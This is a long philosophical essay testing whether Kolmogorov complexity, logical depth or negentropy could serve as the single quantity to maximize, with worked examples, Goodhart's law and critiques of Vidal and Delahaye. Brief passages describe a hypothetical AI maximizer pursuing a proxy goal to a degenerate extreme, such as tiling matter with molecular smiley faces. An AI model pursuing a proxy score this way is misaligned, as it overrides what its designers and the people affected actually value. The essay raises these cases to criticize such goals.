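# Whether Complexity, Logical Depth or Negentropy Can Serve as the Thing to Maximize

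## How to test a quantity proposed as the thing to maximize

An axiology is a theory of what is good in itself, rather than as a means to something else. A complexity axiology is one on which complexity, order or some related formal quantity is good in itself. Its proponents usually also urge agents to produce as much of the quantity as possible, which makes it a maximand, the one number that all action should increase. The idea appeals to people because organisms, cities, symphonies and scientific theories are all intricate, and people mind when someone destroys them. A formula for intricacy might also let two parties with nothing else in common agree on what is worth keeping.

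That hope explains why the proposals address such different audiences. Freitas (1979), in *Xenology*, wanted rules for first contact between alien species, and told all living beings to maximize the universe's negentropy, roughly its order. Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, address any agent that values things, whether human, robot, software or extraterrestrial. They choose logical depth, roughly the computing time it takes to build an object from its shortest description. *Complex-Information Ethics Theory* ascribes intrinsic ethical value to complex systems. Other proposals are meant for machines. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber, as Yudkowsky recounts in *Unforeseen maximum*, told a 2009 conference that an AI's best goal is to keep improving its compression of what it senses. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Use logical depth relative to human history as objective function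 for superintelligence*, offers its formula as the goal for an omnipotent machine. More recently, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from the pro-technology movement effective accelerationism, recommends siding with a thermodynamic trend toward civilizations that capture ever more free energy, with no special loyalty to biological life.

Yudkowsky, who writes on AI alignment, argues in *Complexity of value* that human values are complex, meaning that no short rule captures them. This is easily confused with the claim that complexity is itself valuable. The argument starts from the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that people value for their own sake, which includes life, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good name. Yudkowsky thinks these items do not reduce to one another, or to a page of computer code. This is a claim about how long a description of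 the good would have to be, and it does not imply that things with long descriptions are good. If anything, it counts against treating complexity as the thing to maximize, since "maximize complexity" is a very short rule. But Yudkowsky grants that nobody can establish the thesis definitely without first settling what makes value claims true, so rejecting the proposals also requires looking at what maximizing each proposed quantity would involve.

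### Entropy and the universal computer

Most of the formulas rest on one of two ideas. Entropy, in physics, is the logarithm of the number of microscopic arrangements that fit a coarse description. If 100 coins on a table are described only by the number of heads, just one arrangement fits "100 heads", so the entropy is log 1, which is zero. About 10²⁹ arrangements fit "50 heads", so the entropy, with logarithms to base 2, is about 96 bits. Negentropy is the amount by which entropy falls short of its maximum, so it is about 96 bits for 100 heads and zero for 50. In information theory, entropy means the average unpredictability of a source of messages, −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the probabilities of the possible messages. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits.

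The other idea is the universal computer, which can run any program that any other computer can, given enough memory and time. If an object is written as a string of 0s and 1s, its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints the string. A second quantity is the time a program of about that length takes to print it. Both depend on the machine, because an operation that takes one instruction on one computer may take a hundred on another. A complete definition therefore has to name a reference machine.

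### The five steps

1. **Say what receives a score and how scores add up.** The bearer might be an object, a planet or a whole history. Vidal and Delahaye list five ways to combine the depths of the parts of a universe: score everything together as one object, add up the separate scores, raise the lowest, raise the highest, or multiply them. The choice matters a good deal. Two identical books, scored as one object, have about the depth of a single book; scored separately and added, they have twice as much. Vidal and Delahaye leave the choice open, on the ground that anyone who wants to maximize happiness faces the same menu. That is a fair defence against the charge of special weakness, but mass copying pays under one rule and is nearly pointless under another, so the test cannot start until someone chooses.

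2. **Fix the free choices in the definition.** These include the reference machine and the coarse description. If one describes the 100 coins by their exact sequence, every state fits one arrangement and all the entropies are zero. There is also the matter of when an object's history begins. Vidal and Delahaye ask whether the computation behind a human being starts at birth, at the origin of life or at the origin of the universe, and do not settle it.

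3. **Find the highest scorer that a given stock of matter, energy and time allows.** The stock has to be finite, because otherwise many quantities have no top: a longer string can always beat a shorter one. The search has to cover everything that someone could build from the stock, including things that nobody would think of building.

4. **Ask whether the winner contains anything worth having.** Ordinary reflective judgment is one standard. The proponent's own examples are another, and a harder one to shrug off. Vidal and Delahaye commend their measure because it accounts for the value of symphonies, novels, scientific theories, endangered species and human lives. If the highest scorer has none of these in it, the trouble does not come from some rival ethics.

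5. **Repair the measure and go back to the start.** A proponent will usually want to add a condition that excludes the bad winner. The amended formula is a new proposal with a new highest scorer.

A proposal can fail in three ways. First, the score may be undefined until someone makes an arbitrary choice, and a different choice could reverse the ranking. Second, there may be no maximum, or no way to find it. Vidal and Delahaye concede that no algorithm computes logical depth in general, but reply that approximations will do, as they do in practice for Kolmogorov complexity. That seems right for ranking a few familiar objects. It is less reassuring for a quantity to be maximized, because an agent that pushes up an approximation will also seek out cases where the approximation is too high. Third, the maximum may exist but be worthless, because the top scorer lacks whatever made the measure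 attractive. This failure, called a degenerate maximum, takes the most work to uncover.

### How a good measure comes to have a bad maximum

Suppose a town gives a prize for the best garden on a 100-square-metre plot, and the judges try to be objective by counting species.

| What is on the plot | Species | Visitors' rating out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Lawn | 5 | 3 |
| Vegetable beds | 40 | 6 |
| Cottage garden | 150 | 9 |
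| Shelf of single seeds in packets | 100,000 | 0 |

The count is an excellent guide over the first three rows. Then a competitor who cares only about the prize lays out seeds in packets one centimetre square. The plot has room for a million packets, so the only limit is how many species the competitor can obtain. The result is a seed store, which nobody would visit as a garden. The judges amend the rule to admit only living, rooted plants, and the competitor returns with trays of seedlings in two-centimetre cells. The plot holds 250,000 cells, so all 100,000 species still fit. The judges can go on to require flowers, survival through a winter and paths between the beds. Each condition brings the rule closer to a description of a garden, and by that stage the judges are relying mostly on their own idea of a garden rather than on the count.

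The general pattern is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who remarked in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to collapse when policymakers use them for control. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace the familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Keith Hoskin and to Marilyn Strathern, who popularized it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) repeats a division of the law into four mechanisms. The garden is a case of "extremal" Goodhart, in which strong optimization moves the choice outside the range where the measure and the goal are correlated. Weak optimization doesn't reveal this problem, so a judge who had seen only lawns and cottage gardens would have had no reason to doubt the count.

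Yudkowsky describes the same problem from the designer's side and calls it an unforeseen maximum. The designer considers some options, sees that the best-scoring one is also good, and concludes that a maximizer will choose it. But the maximizer searches a larger set of options. In Yudkowsky's example, a designer gives an AI the goal of producing smiles and pictures happy people, but the AI turns all the matter in reach into tiny molecular smiley faces. Yudkowsky suggests that designers miss such options because people search for plans that are both high in value and normal, and the highest-scoring plan is neither. For step four, this means that a list of symphonies and species can show that some valued things score well, but not what scores best.

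But this collapse does not always happen. Majka and El-Mhamdi write the measure M as the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ, and model optimization as raising a threshold m and keeping only the cases where M exceeds it. If G and ξ both follow bell curves and G varies more, the expected goal rises with the threshold. With variances of 4 and 1 and no correlation between them, it is about 0.8m. The correlation between measure and goal falls toward zero among the surviving cases, but the goal keeps growing, so they call this case benign. They also construct a case where very large discrepancies are much more common than very large values of the goal, and tend to occur where the goal is small. There the expected goal shrinks toward zero, roughly as 1/m² for one setting of their formula, which gives about 0.01 at a threshold of 10 and 0.0001 at 100. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) draws a similar lesson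 from earlier results, that the outcome depends on whether the goal or the discrepancy has the heavier tail, meaning the greater share of extreme values. So citing Goodhart's law against a complexity measure is not enough, and someone has to carry out step three to see what scores highest.

### Whether extreme cases are fair evidence

The objection that nobody intends to build the highest scorer does little to defend a claim that a quantity is the only good. If a quantity is the one thing good in itself, a world with more of it is better than a world with less, whatever else the two contain, and the world with the most is the best possible. Vidal and Delahaye suggest that the rise of organized complexity could replace human happiness as the utility function of a utilitarian theory. Freitas tells living beings to *always* maximize negentropy. Someone who means to install such a goal in an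 omnipotent machine does intend the extreme. Weaker claims are less vulnerable to this test. A person who holds that complexity is one good among several can say that a bad outcome with the highest score lacks the others, and a person who treats complexity as a rough sign of value can stop using it where it misleads.

A more serious worry is that the judgment in step four may be worthless as evidence, because it relies on human reactions to extreme worlds. The philosopher John Broome, quoted in Pummer's *Intuitions about large number cases* (2013), writes that we have "no reason to trust anyone's intuitions about very large numbers". Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) uses this worry to defend the Repugnant Conclusion, which holds that a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller population of very happy ones. The argument starts with a million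 people at welfare level 100. Raising them to 101 and adding 99 million people at level 1, whose lives are still worth living, looks like an improvement. So does then moving everyone to level 3, which increases both the total and the average. Yet most people think the resulting world is worse than the first. Huemer thinks this reaction is mistaken, partly because all huge numbers feel alike and partly because people picture which world they would rather live in.

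Pummer replies by comparing two years of torture for one person with a mild hangnail pain for each of very many people. Many people, though not everyone, judge that the torture is worse than 4 years' worth of hangnail pain, or 8, or 128, and many of them grow no less confident as the figure rises. If some enormous number would change their judgment, Pummer argues, their confidence should start to fall before the figure gets that high. The argument gives a reason only to people whose confidence doesn't fall, and Pummer makes no claim about the rest. Mogensen (2022), in *Against Large Number Scepticism*, also finds the case for distrust unconvincing.

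Whoever is right in population ethics, the sceptics' argument is weaker when applied to complexity measures, because many degenerate maxima have small versions. A judge can compare one drawer of seed packets with one flower bed without having to imagine a large number. If the drawer has nothing of what makes a garden good, it is hard to see how a warehouse of drawers would acquire it. Huemer's own criteria for revising an intuition, which include conflict with other firm intuitions and several independent arguments on the other side, also give less reason to revise this one. The Repugnant Conclusion can be proved from attractive premises, but the only argument for preferring the seed store is the formula being tested.

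A defender could still reply that every theory goes wrong at the limit. Scott Alexander's 2018 essay *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through the middle of a city and then separate. The systems agree about theft and charity because the same ordinary cases shaped all of them, but at the extremes utilitarianism ends in a universe tiled with rats on heroin. Yudkowsky says the best outcome for a pure happiness maximizer is a large number of brains set to maximum happiness. Carl Shulman introduced the word *hedonium* in 2012 for resources arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Vidal and Delahaye repeatedly argue that rival theories have similar difficulties, though they have in mind the difficulties of measuring and distributing happiness rather than its extremes.

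The parity with hedonism protects a complexity axiology only from the complaint that its best world is strange. Many people recoil from hedonium, but it contains pleasure, which nearly everyone counts as good for whoever feels it, and some utilitarians would welcome a universe full of it. A complexity measure passes step four on equal terms if whatever scores highest contains something that somebody could value for a reason other than the score. A proponent can still call the winner the best world if it contains nothing of that kind, but this gives up the original argument for the formula, which relied on the value of symphonies and endangered species.

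## Maximizing Kolmogorov complexity

The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is K(x) = min{|p| : U(p) = x}, the length in bits of the shortest program p that makes the reference machine U print x and then stop. Changing the machine shifts the scores by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the strings are. The definition doesn't limit the program's running time or consider what the string means. The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Complexity Measures*, calls it the first and still the classic measure of complexity, so it is a natural one to test first.

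### Four strings of the same length

A novel of 600,000 characters, stored at eight bits per character, is a string of 4.8 million bits. A string of 4.8 million zeros is just as long but has a tiny Kolmogorov complexity, because a program that prints it needs only a loop and the number 4,800,000, which takes 23 bits in binary. Chaitin (1974), in *Information-Theoretic Computational Complexity*, gives the program length for n copies of one digit as log₂ n + c, where c is the fixed length of the loop. The first 4.8 million binary digits of π follow the same rule with a larger c, because the program has to include a method for calculating π. They do not look simple, though. The physicist Murray Gell-Mann remarked that someone given the second million bits of π might take them for random at first, and could describe them very quickly after a hint. For a string of coin flips, no hint is likely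 to help, and the program has to contain the flips themselves.

The novel falls in between, because English is partly predictable. Its complexity is at most the size of a compressed file plus a program to unpack it. For Wikipedia text, *Know Your Limits* (2025) gives 2.58 bits per character for the common compression program gzip and 0.85 for a method that uses a language model. The model assigns a probability q to each possible next piece of text, and arithmetic coding then uses about −log₂ q bits to encode the piece that actually comes, so an expected word takes almost no bits and a surprising one takes many. At those rates, the novel compresses to about 1.5 million bits with gzip or 0.5 million with the language model. The second figure is probably too low because, as *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) points out, ordinary compression programs start with no knowledge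 of the text, while a language model has been trained in advance. A program that prints the novel from scratch would have to include what the model learned or reproduce it.

| String of 4.8 million bits | What the program contains | Approximate complexity in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A loop and the length | 23 plus a small constant |
| Digits of π | A method for calculating π and the length | 23 plus perhaps a few thousand |
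| A novel | Compressed text and a way to unpack it | 0.5 to 1.5 million |
| Coin flips | The flips | 4.8 million |

### Why almost every string is near the maximum

No string of n bits has a Kolmogorov complexity much above n, because a program can always contain the string and print it. Most strings don't have a complexity much below n either, which can be proved by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits, and shortening one by more than 10 bits requires a program of at most n − 11 bits that prints it. There are 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 programs that short, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, can be shortened by more than 10 bits. For strings of 20 bits, for example, there are 1,023 short enough programs and 1,048,576 strings.

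Bédard (2025) notes in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* that even this count is an overestimate, since some of the short programs never stop, some print strings of other lengths, and some print the same string as another program. Larger savings are rarer still. At the Wikipedia rate, gzip shortens the novel by more than 3 million bits, and fewer than one string in 10⁹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ can be shortened that much.

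The highest-scoring strings are therefore random. A readable book can't be among them, because the regularities of spelling and grammar that make it readable also allow a program shorter than the book to print it. A perfectly compressed novel does score near the maximum for its own length. If a much shorter program could print the compressed file, that program plus the unpacking instructions would print the novel, so the compression would not have been perfect. But a disk full of perfectly compressed literature would score about as high as a disk full of coin flips, so a maximizer would have no reason to have the books written.

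Bennett argues in *Complexity in the Universe* that the information in an organized object reflects its leftover randomness rather than its organization. In a genome, it measures how much the sequence could vary while still letting the organism survive. For example, proteins that do apparently identical jobs in different species differ by several percent. Bennett calls these differences frozen accidents, because evolution might just as well have produced others. Such accidents raise the genome's Kolmogorov complexity, while the requirement that the organism function lowers it.

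### Libraries and hot gas

A library of a million novels like the one above contains 4.8 trillion bits, but its complexity is at most about 1.5 trillion bits. An agent that overwrote every book with coin flips would more than triple the score. Adding books can lower the score. Jorge Luis Borges imagined a Library of Babel that holds every possible book. Arbital's *Algorithmic complexity* observes that this library is far less complex than a real one that holds only some of those books. A short program can list every combination of letters, but specifying which ones people wrote takes many more bits.

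Much the same is true of matter. Scoring a physical object requires recording its microscopic state as a string. *Algorithmic independence of initial condition and dynamical law in thermodynamics* (2015) explains that the complexity of a typical state can be estimated from its entropy, since both amount to the number of bits needed to pick out one arrangement among all those that fit the coarse description. The match is less direct for continuous quantities such as position, where Bennett notes that it depends on the coarse-graining.

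Liquid water at room temperature has an entropy of about 12 bits per molecule, and steam at the boiling point has about 34. A 70-kilogram person contains roughly 1.4 × 10²⁷ water molecules, so turning just that water into steam adds about 3 × 10²⁸ bits of complexity. The difference between a living body and a dead one is far too small to show up in such a total. This comparison keeps the atoms the same and lets the gas expand. A body-sized flask of thin gas would score lower than the person because it has far fewer atoms. With a fixed stock of matter and energy, then, Kolmogorov complexity is highest in roughly the most mixed and disordered state that the stock allows. This is nearly the opposite of what Freitas wanted when he told living beings to maximize negentropy.

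### How little a deterministic process can add

Some things that people would call complex have very low Kolmogorov complexity if a computer produced them by following fixed rules. Shen (2015) proves in *Around Kolmogorov complexity* that for any computable process f there is a constant c such that K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + c for every input x on which the process finishes. This is because the shortest program for x, followed by the instructions for f, is a program for f(x). If the process runs step by step, the program must also specify the number of steps t, which takes about log₂ t bits. Aaronson concludes in *The First Law of Complexodynamics* that the complexity of a deterministic system can grow at most logarithmically with time.

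Yudkowsky, in *Complexity and Intelligence*, applies this to a simulated evolution. A program sets up a synthetic biology, makes 10⁴⁴ organisms compete (one estimate of the number of creatures that have ever lived on Earth) and prints the winner. However intricate the winner is, it has no more Kolmogorov complexity than the code that specified the tournament. Picking out one moment from a run of 10⁴⁴ steps would add about 150 bits, the same as flipping a coin 150 times. Yudkowsky notes that a few million random changes to the simulated organisms would raise their Kolmogorov complexity enormously. To raise it as fast as possible, the changes have to be purposeless, because changes that follow some standard of improvement can be described more briefly by stating the standard.

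The obvious reply is that real evolution involves chance, and Aaronson agrees that complexity grows much faster in probabilistic systems. But the bits a real genome gains this way record the accidents of mutation, and natural selection discards most of the variants, which keeps its Kolmogorov complexity below that of a random sequence of the same length.

Another possible repair is to count only programs that finish quickly, which Aaronson considers when using Kolmogorov complexity as a stand-in for entropy. A long simulation would then no longer count as a short description of its winner, so the winner could score well. Coin flips would still score highest, because a program that just prints them is as fast as any.

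The result also depends on what the agent scores. Yudkowsky estimates that the entire history of the universe, with every civilization and work of art in it, might have a complexity of about 500 bits, or however many it takes to write down the true laws of physics. Earth alone would score far more, since a program that prints only Earth also has to specify where in the universe to find it. If the laws are deterministic, or if the calculation includes every quantum branch, an agent told to maximize the score of the whole universe cannot change that score, because the laws and the starting state already determine it. If the agent scores only its own region, it will again maximize the score by making noise.

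### Reversing the sign

Minimizing Kolmogorov complexity would avoid the noise at the top of the scale, but it would favor emptiness and repetition. Yudkowsky says in the same essay that simplicity, rather than complexity, is the admirable virtue. People admire a simple theory when it explains many observations, though, and a minimizer would prefer a world with nothing to explain. The simplest string is the empty one, followed by strings such as a row of zeros. A minimizer in charge of the library would erase it. If it had to keep the matter, it could cool everything into perfect crystals, which take little more to describe than one repeating unit and the number of repeats. If it had to keep one book, it could fill the remaining shelves with copies, because describing a trillion copies takes only about 40 bits more than describing one.

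### Why the score cannot be computed

No program can compute K(x) for every string x. If one existed, a second program could use it to go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each and print the first that has a complexity above a million bits. If the first program and the extra instructions take 10,000 bits, and stating the number one million takes about 41 more, the second program is about 10,041 bits long. Yet it prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. (If the first program were longer than a million bits, a higher threshold would give the same result.) Bédard presents the proof as a formal version of Berry's paradox, which concerns the smallest number that nobody can describe in fewer than a certain number of syllables.

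Upper limits are easier to find. One can run all the short programs for longer and longer and record the shortest that has printed x so far. Shen shows that this estimate eventually falls to the true value, but there is no general way to tell when it has, because a shorter program may still be running. Lower limits mostly cannot be proved. Chaitin showed that every formal system of axioms has a ceiling, and the system cannot prove that any particular string has a complexity above it. Shen estimates the ceiling at no more than 100,000 bits for most natural choices. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity above 100,000 bits, but standard arithmetic and set theory cannot prove it.

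This does not stop a maximizer that has a physical source of randomness. It can flip coins without computing anything, and by the counting argument more than 999 runs in 1,000 will produce a string within 10 bits of the maximum complexity. An agent that relies on a computable estimate, however, can get a high score for a simple string. Aaronson's *In Defense of Kolmogorov Complexity* recommends the size of a gzip file as a practical upper limit, and it works well for comparing DNA sequences. But gzip finds no usable pattern in the binary digits of π, so an agent that maximized gzip size could fill its memory with them and get an estimate of 4.8 million bits for a string whose true complexity is a few thousand.

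### Who has wanted more of it

Hardly anyone has proposed maximizing Kolmogorov complexity itself. The closest is probably a LessWrong contributor's suggestion that common moral judgments rest on some intuitive notion of complexity, which would explain why happiness from a work of art seems better than happiness from a wire and a battery. The same contributor noted that Kolmogorov complexity is large for random values. When a reader remarked that pursuing complexity at face value would mean pursuing entropy, the contributor agreed and added that heating a person to the highest attainable temperature would achieve this.

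Yudkowsky was disputing a claim about how an AI can improve itself, not about what it should maximize. Some people had argued that an AI needs a rich supply of outside data to improve, because a closed system cannot increase its Kolmogorov complexity. Yudkowsky replied that taking in random bits would also increase that complexity, but would not make anyone better at mathematics.

Most advocates of complexity mean organized complexity, structure that is neither plain repetition nor randomness, and they reject Kolmogorov complexity for much the same reasons as its critics. Vidal and Delahaye deny that more bits of information simply mean more value. Their own measure, logical depth, gives coin flips a low score because the program that prints them does almost no computation.

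## Maximizing logical depth

The IBM physicist Charles Bennett devised logical depth to describe what increases when life develops on a dead planet. He concluded that things that seem complex, such as a fossil, a book or a dead body, share a long history, without which nobody would expect to find them. The ability to grow or adapt can't be what increases, because these things do neither. Free energy, the energy available to do work, can't be either, because a vat of nitroglycerine has more of it than a human body.

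### Counting the steps

The simplest version, which Vidal and Delahaye use, takes the shortest program that prints an object and counts the steps it runs. Bennett's version also admits somewhat longer programs, provided that they contain little redundancy. Bennett (2018), in *Occam's Razor, Boltzmann's Brain and Wigner's Friend*, gives this formula:

Dₛ(x) = min{T(p) : U(p) = x and |p| − |p*| < s}

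Here T(p) is the number of steps program p runs, p* is the shortest program that prints p, and s is the significance parameter. So |p| − |p*| is the number of bits by which p can be compressed, and the depth of x is the running time of the fastest program that prints x and can't be compressed by s bits or more.

The longer programs matter because the shortest one may be slow by accident. Suppose the shortest program for a string has 5,000 bits and runs for 10¹⁵ steps, while a second program has 5,003 bits, can't be compressed by as much as 20 bits, and runs for a million steps. In Bennett's illustration, a monkey typing random bits would type the second program one-eighth as often as the first, which is far too often to conclude that the string took 10¹⁵ steps to make. On a slightly different reference machine, the second program might be the shorter one. With s set at 20, the second program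 counts, and the string's depth is a million steps.

A larger s makes a claim of depth stronger. If a string has a depth of 10¹⁵ at s = 100, every program that produces it in fewer steps can be compressed by at least 100 bits. Bennett describes those surplus bits as ad hoc assumptions. Believing that the string arose faster is like believing that someone correctly called 100 coin tosses in a row.

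The 4.8 million zeros and the 4.8 million coin flips are both shallow. A loop prints the zeros in a few million steps, hardly more than it takes to write them down. The coin flips take no longer, because their shortest program already contains them and only has to copy them out. A program could copy out the 4.8 million digits of π just as quickly, but that program could be compressed by nearly 4.8 million bits, so it doesn't count at any sensible value of s. The programs that do count have to calculate the digits. A short textbook method needs something like 10¹³ steps. Faster methods need perhaps a thousandth as many, and the depth is the lower figure unless their longer programs can be compressed by s bits. Vidal and Delahaye give the digits of π as an example of great depth, but Bennett says only that they may be deep, because a short, fast program might exist.

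### Why depth grows slowly

Under Bennett's slow growth law, a fast deterministic process cannot turn a shallow object into a deep one, and a fast process that uses chance can do so only with low probability. Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* states the definition of depth in contrapositive form, which makes the proof easier to follow. An object is d-deep with s bits of significance if every program that prints it in fewer than d steps is compressible by at least s bits.

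Suppose that a fast, incompressible program p prints a shallow object x, and that a fast process f turns x into y. Then "run p, then apply f" is a fast program for y. If y were deep with s = 2,000, this combined program would be compressible by 2,000 bits. The instructions for f might take 500 bits, so p would have to be compressible by about 1,500 bits. But p is incompressible, so y can't be deep. Adding coin tosses to the process can make y deep only if the tosses happen to be compressible, and the chance of that halves with each additional bit of compression.

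In Bennett's example, a flask of sterile nutrient does not turn into a living culture by itself, but a single bacterium can soon fill it with descendants. The first bacterium raises the flask's depth enormously, and the billions that follow add very little, because copying is fast.

### An ethics of organized complexity

In *Computation and Civilization* (2013), Bennett asked whether the theory of computation could supply a standard of ethical or cultural value that is not centred on humans. Vidal and Delahaye think it can. They equate organized complexity with logical depth, hold that such complexity is good in itself, and say that an object has more value the harder it would be to rebuild. Nick Szabo's *From Algorithmic Information Theory* (2012) likewise equates depth with the amount of computation needed to replace an object, which need not match what the object is worth.

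Vidal and Delahaye state three imperatives. The first is to preserve organized complexity, as museums, nature reserves and computer backups do. The second is to augment it. Because of the slow growth law, this takes time and has to build on earlier work. The third is to recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it. A composer who writes a piece of music adds complexity, and recording the piece makes its loss less likely. Someone who founds a library for recordings, or helps a government raise taxes for libraries, works at a higher level. A library's security system has little complexity of its own but has value under the third imperative.

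These principles yield many familiar judgments. Killing a person is bad because every person has great depth. A member of an endangered species deserves more care than a member of a common one, because nobody could recover its complexity once the species died out. The most important scientific theories are those that took the most effort.

### Identical books and identical people

Suppose a book takes 10¹⁵ steps to compute from its shortest description. Copying its 4.8 million bits takes perhaps 10 million more steps, so two identical books together have a depth of 1.00000001 × 10¹⁵. Scoring them separately and adding the results gives 2 × 10¹⁵.

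Vidal and Delahaye's five rules for combining scores can therefore rank the same shelves quite differently. The table below applies when different books have nothing in common and the reference machine takes one step at a time.

| Rule | Two copies of a book of depth 10 | Two different books, of depths 10 and 3 | Two different books of depth 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score the shelf as a whole | 10 | 13 | 14 |
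| Add the scores | 20 | 13 | 14 |
| Take the lowest | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| Take the highest | 10 | 10 | 7 |
| Multiply the scores | 100 | 30 | 49 |

The two copies come last on the top row and first, or tied for first, on all the others.

Scoring the parts separately has another odd result, because two shallow strings can be deep together. If someone encrypts a book by combining it bit by bit with a random key, the key and the encrypted text are each as shallow as coin flips, but anyone with both can quickly recover the book. If a library were encrypted this way and the key stored in another building, adding the depths of the two buildings would count nearly all of the library's value as lost, while scoring them together would count none of it as lost.

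Scoring everything as a whole seems about right for books, since a reader who loses one copy can pick up another. People are a harder case, because Vidal and Delahaye intend their ethics to cover software agents too, and two pieces of software can be exactly identical. If someone deletes one of two identical software people, the whole loses almost no depth. But if such beings have lives that matter to them, the survival of one copy doesn't help the one that was deleted.

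Much the same reasoning applies to ordinary people as to exact duplicates. Zenil (2018), in *A Review and Introduction to New Aspects of Digital and Computational Approaches*, notes that two beings do not have twice the depth of one, because of redundancy. Suppose, for illustration, that the evolution that all humans share takes 10⁴⁰ steps to compute and that each person's own growth and experience take 10²⁵ more. Killing all but one of 8 billion people would then lower humanity's depth by less than 0.001%.

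So the great depth of each person supports a ban on murder only if people's depths count separately. But then copies count too, and the easiest way to get a high score is to copy something small and deep. Bennett thinks that even a single DNA molecule contains evidence of the biosphere's long history. A gram of DNA holds about 300 billion human genomes, more than thirty for every person alive, so a few grams in a test tube could outscore humanity. Vidal and Delahaye could refuse to count molecules, since the components they mention are things like humans, countries and galaxies. But to include people and leave out DNA, they would have to make the judgment that the formula is supposed to provide. The other rules don't help, because multiplying depths also favors copies, raising the lowest score takes a speck of DNA in every component, and raising the highest takes only one deep object.

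### The deepest object that time allows

Scoring the whole as one object at least gives almost no credit for copies. By the slow growth law, an agent that has time for T computing steps cannot add much more than T to the depth of the whole. It adds the most depth if every step affects the result and no faster computation could produce it.

A table of answers to hard puzzles would be logically deep. It could cover a trillion yes-or-no puzzles, each of which takes a billion steps to solve because no method is much better than trial and error. A million processors, each running a billion steps a second, could solve them all in under two weeks, and the answers would fit on a 125-gigabyte drive. A short program that generates the puzzles and solves them in turn would take 10²¹ steps to produce the table. A faster program could contain 1,000 of the answers, but this would make it compressible by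 about 1,000 bits and save only a billionth of the steps.

Even a system with little memory could reach great depth. Bennett puts the greatest depth that a system with N bits of memory could reach at around 2ᴺ steps, assuming, as most complexity theorists do, that some calculations need vastly more time than memory. For 10,000 bits, less than a page of text, that is about 10³⁰¹⁰ steps.

Which object is deepest depends on the reference machine. On a machine that works through one step at a time, all 10²¹ steps count toward the puzzle table's depth. Bennett also considers a parallel machine, which runs simultaneous processes in no extra time. On that machine the table is little more than a billion steps deep, and a long chain of steps, each needing the result of the one before, is deeper. The agent could produce such a chain by scrambling a number over and over for a year and writing down every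 billionth result. Neither this record nor the puzzle table requires anyone to be alive.

Most molecular motion in a living body is heat, which leaves no lasting record, so the enormous computation needed to simulate it doesn't show that living things produce more depth than matter arranged for long calculations. Similarly, Bennett would not call an old rock deep if a computer could quickly reproduce its aging. Nobody knows how much depth a year of human life adds, but it would be a remarkable coincidence if bodies that evolved to eat, sleep and reproduce were also the best way to arrange atoms for long calculations. The agent would also keep the depth that evolution has already produced, but it would need only a few samples to do so.

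The puzzle table may have some value. Bennett calls an object "wise" if it is deep and also makes many other deep objects quick to compute, and answers to hard problems are the main example. Mathematicians would be glad to have some of these tables. But a table of answers to questions nobody would ever ask is just as deep if it takes as long to compute, so an agent that maximizes depth has no reason to choose useful questions or to leave anyone alive to use the answers.

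Zenil suggests that if depth were the goal for people and machines, all human resources would go into computing the table that shows which programs eventually stop. *Bridging Computational Notions of Depth* (2024) explains that this table is deep even by a strict standard for infinite sequences that excludes every computable sequence, including the digits of π. No program can complete the table, but an agent could keep extending a partial version forever.

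### Bitcoin as a test case

Vidal and Delahaye themselves praise an object of this general kind, Bitcoin's blockchain. They call its great logical depth remarkable and offer it as a concrete example of a link between depth and intrinsic value. The blockchain is a public record of payments, grouped into blocks. To add a block, a computer called a miner tries one number after another until it finds one that makes the block's hash, a scrambled summary of its contents, begin with a long run of zeros. A recent block takes something like 10²³ or 10²⁴ attempts, so guessing the right number on the first try would take nearly 80 bits of luck.

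The blockchain is very deep by Bennett's definition if the hash function has no shortcut. A short program that outputs the blockchain can leave out the winning numbers and search for them again, which takes an immense number of steps. A fast program has to contain them, so it can be compressed by tens of millions of bits over the whole chain.

Vidal and Delahaye add that this depth makes the record nearly impossible to falsify, which is useful to people who want to pay one another. But a miner can also add a block that records only the miner's own reward, and the search takes just as long. A chain of such blocks would be about as deep as the real one but useless to buyers and sellers. Zenil objects that mining increases the world's depth without any evident benefit while using up natural resources. Vidal and Delahaye seem to have no grounds for objecting to a planet covered in mining machines,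 since it would have far more of the property they praise in Bitcoin.

The machines would not have to keep running, either. Depth is a property of the finished record, whether or not anyone reads it. Bennett deliberately chose a measure of structure rather than function, so that dead bodies and fossils could count as complex. When someone at a conference asked about the complexity of a flask after its bacteria had died, Bennett answered that it would be lower but probably still "pretty deep" immediately afterward, and that the contents would become shallow only after decaying completely. By the same reasoning, killing people painlessly and freezing them at once would reduce depth very little. Once a record is complete, maximizing depth gives a reason to keep its makers only if they are the best means of protecting it or producing the next one.

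Bennett never claimed that deep things are always valuable, and depth can be a poor guide to value even when no one is trying to maximize it. Outside the conference hotel, Bennett found a pull-tab from a beer can and called it "trivial and worthless". Yet it was so unlikely to exist without a civilization that it probably made the ground it lay on nearly as deep as the civilization that produced it. When another participant asked how it compared with the Alhambra, the medieval palace in Granada, Bennett replied, "The Alhambra is deeper, but maybe not much."

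### The replies from Vidal and Delahaye

Vidal and Delahaye do not discuss the extreme cases, but several of their replies to other objections bear on them. To the objection that a murderer, being as complex as anyone else, would deserve as much respect, they answer that the three imperatives work together and apply to society as well as to the individual. A murderer has destroyed complexity and may destroy more, but execution would destroy the murderer's own, so society has to look for a way to preserve both the murderer's complexity and other people's. If a dictatorship and a democracy are equally complex, they consider the better one to be whichever will produce more complexity. They expect that to be the democracy, but they accept that totalitarian societies would be preferable if they proved better at preserving and creating complexity.

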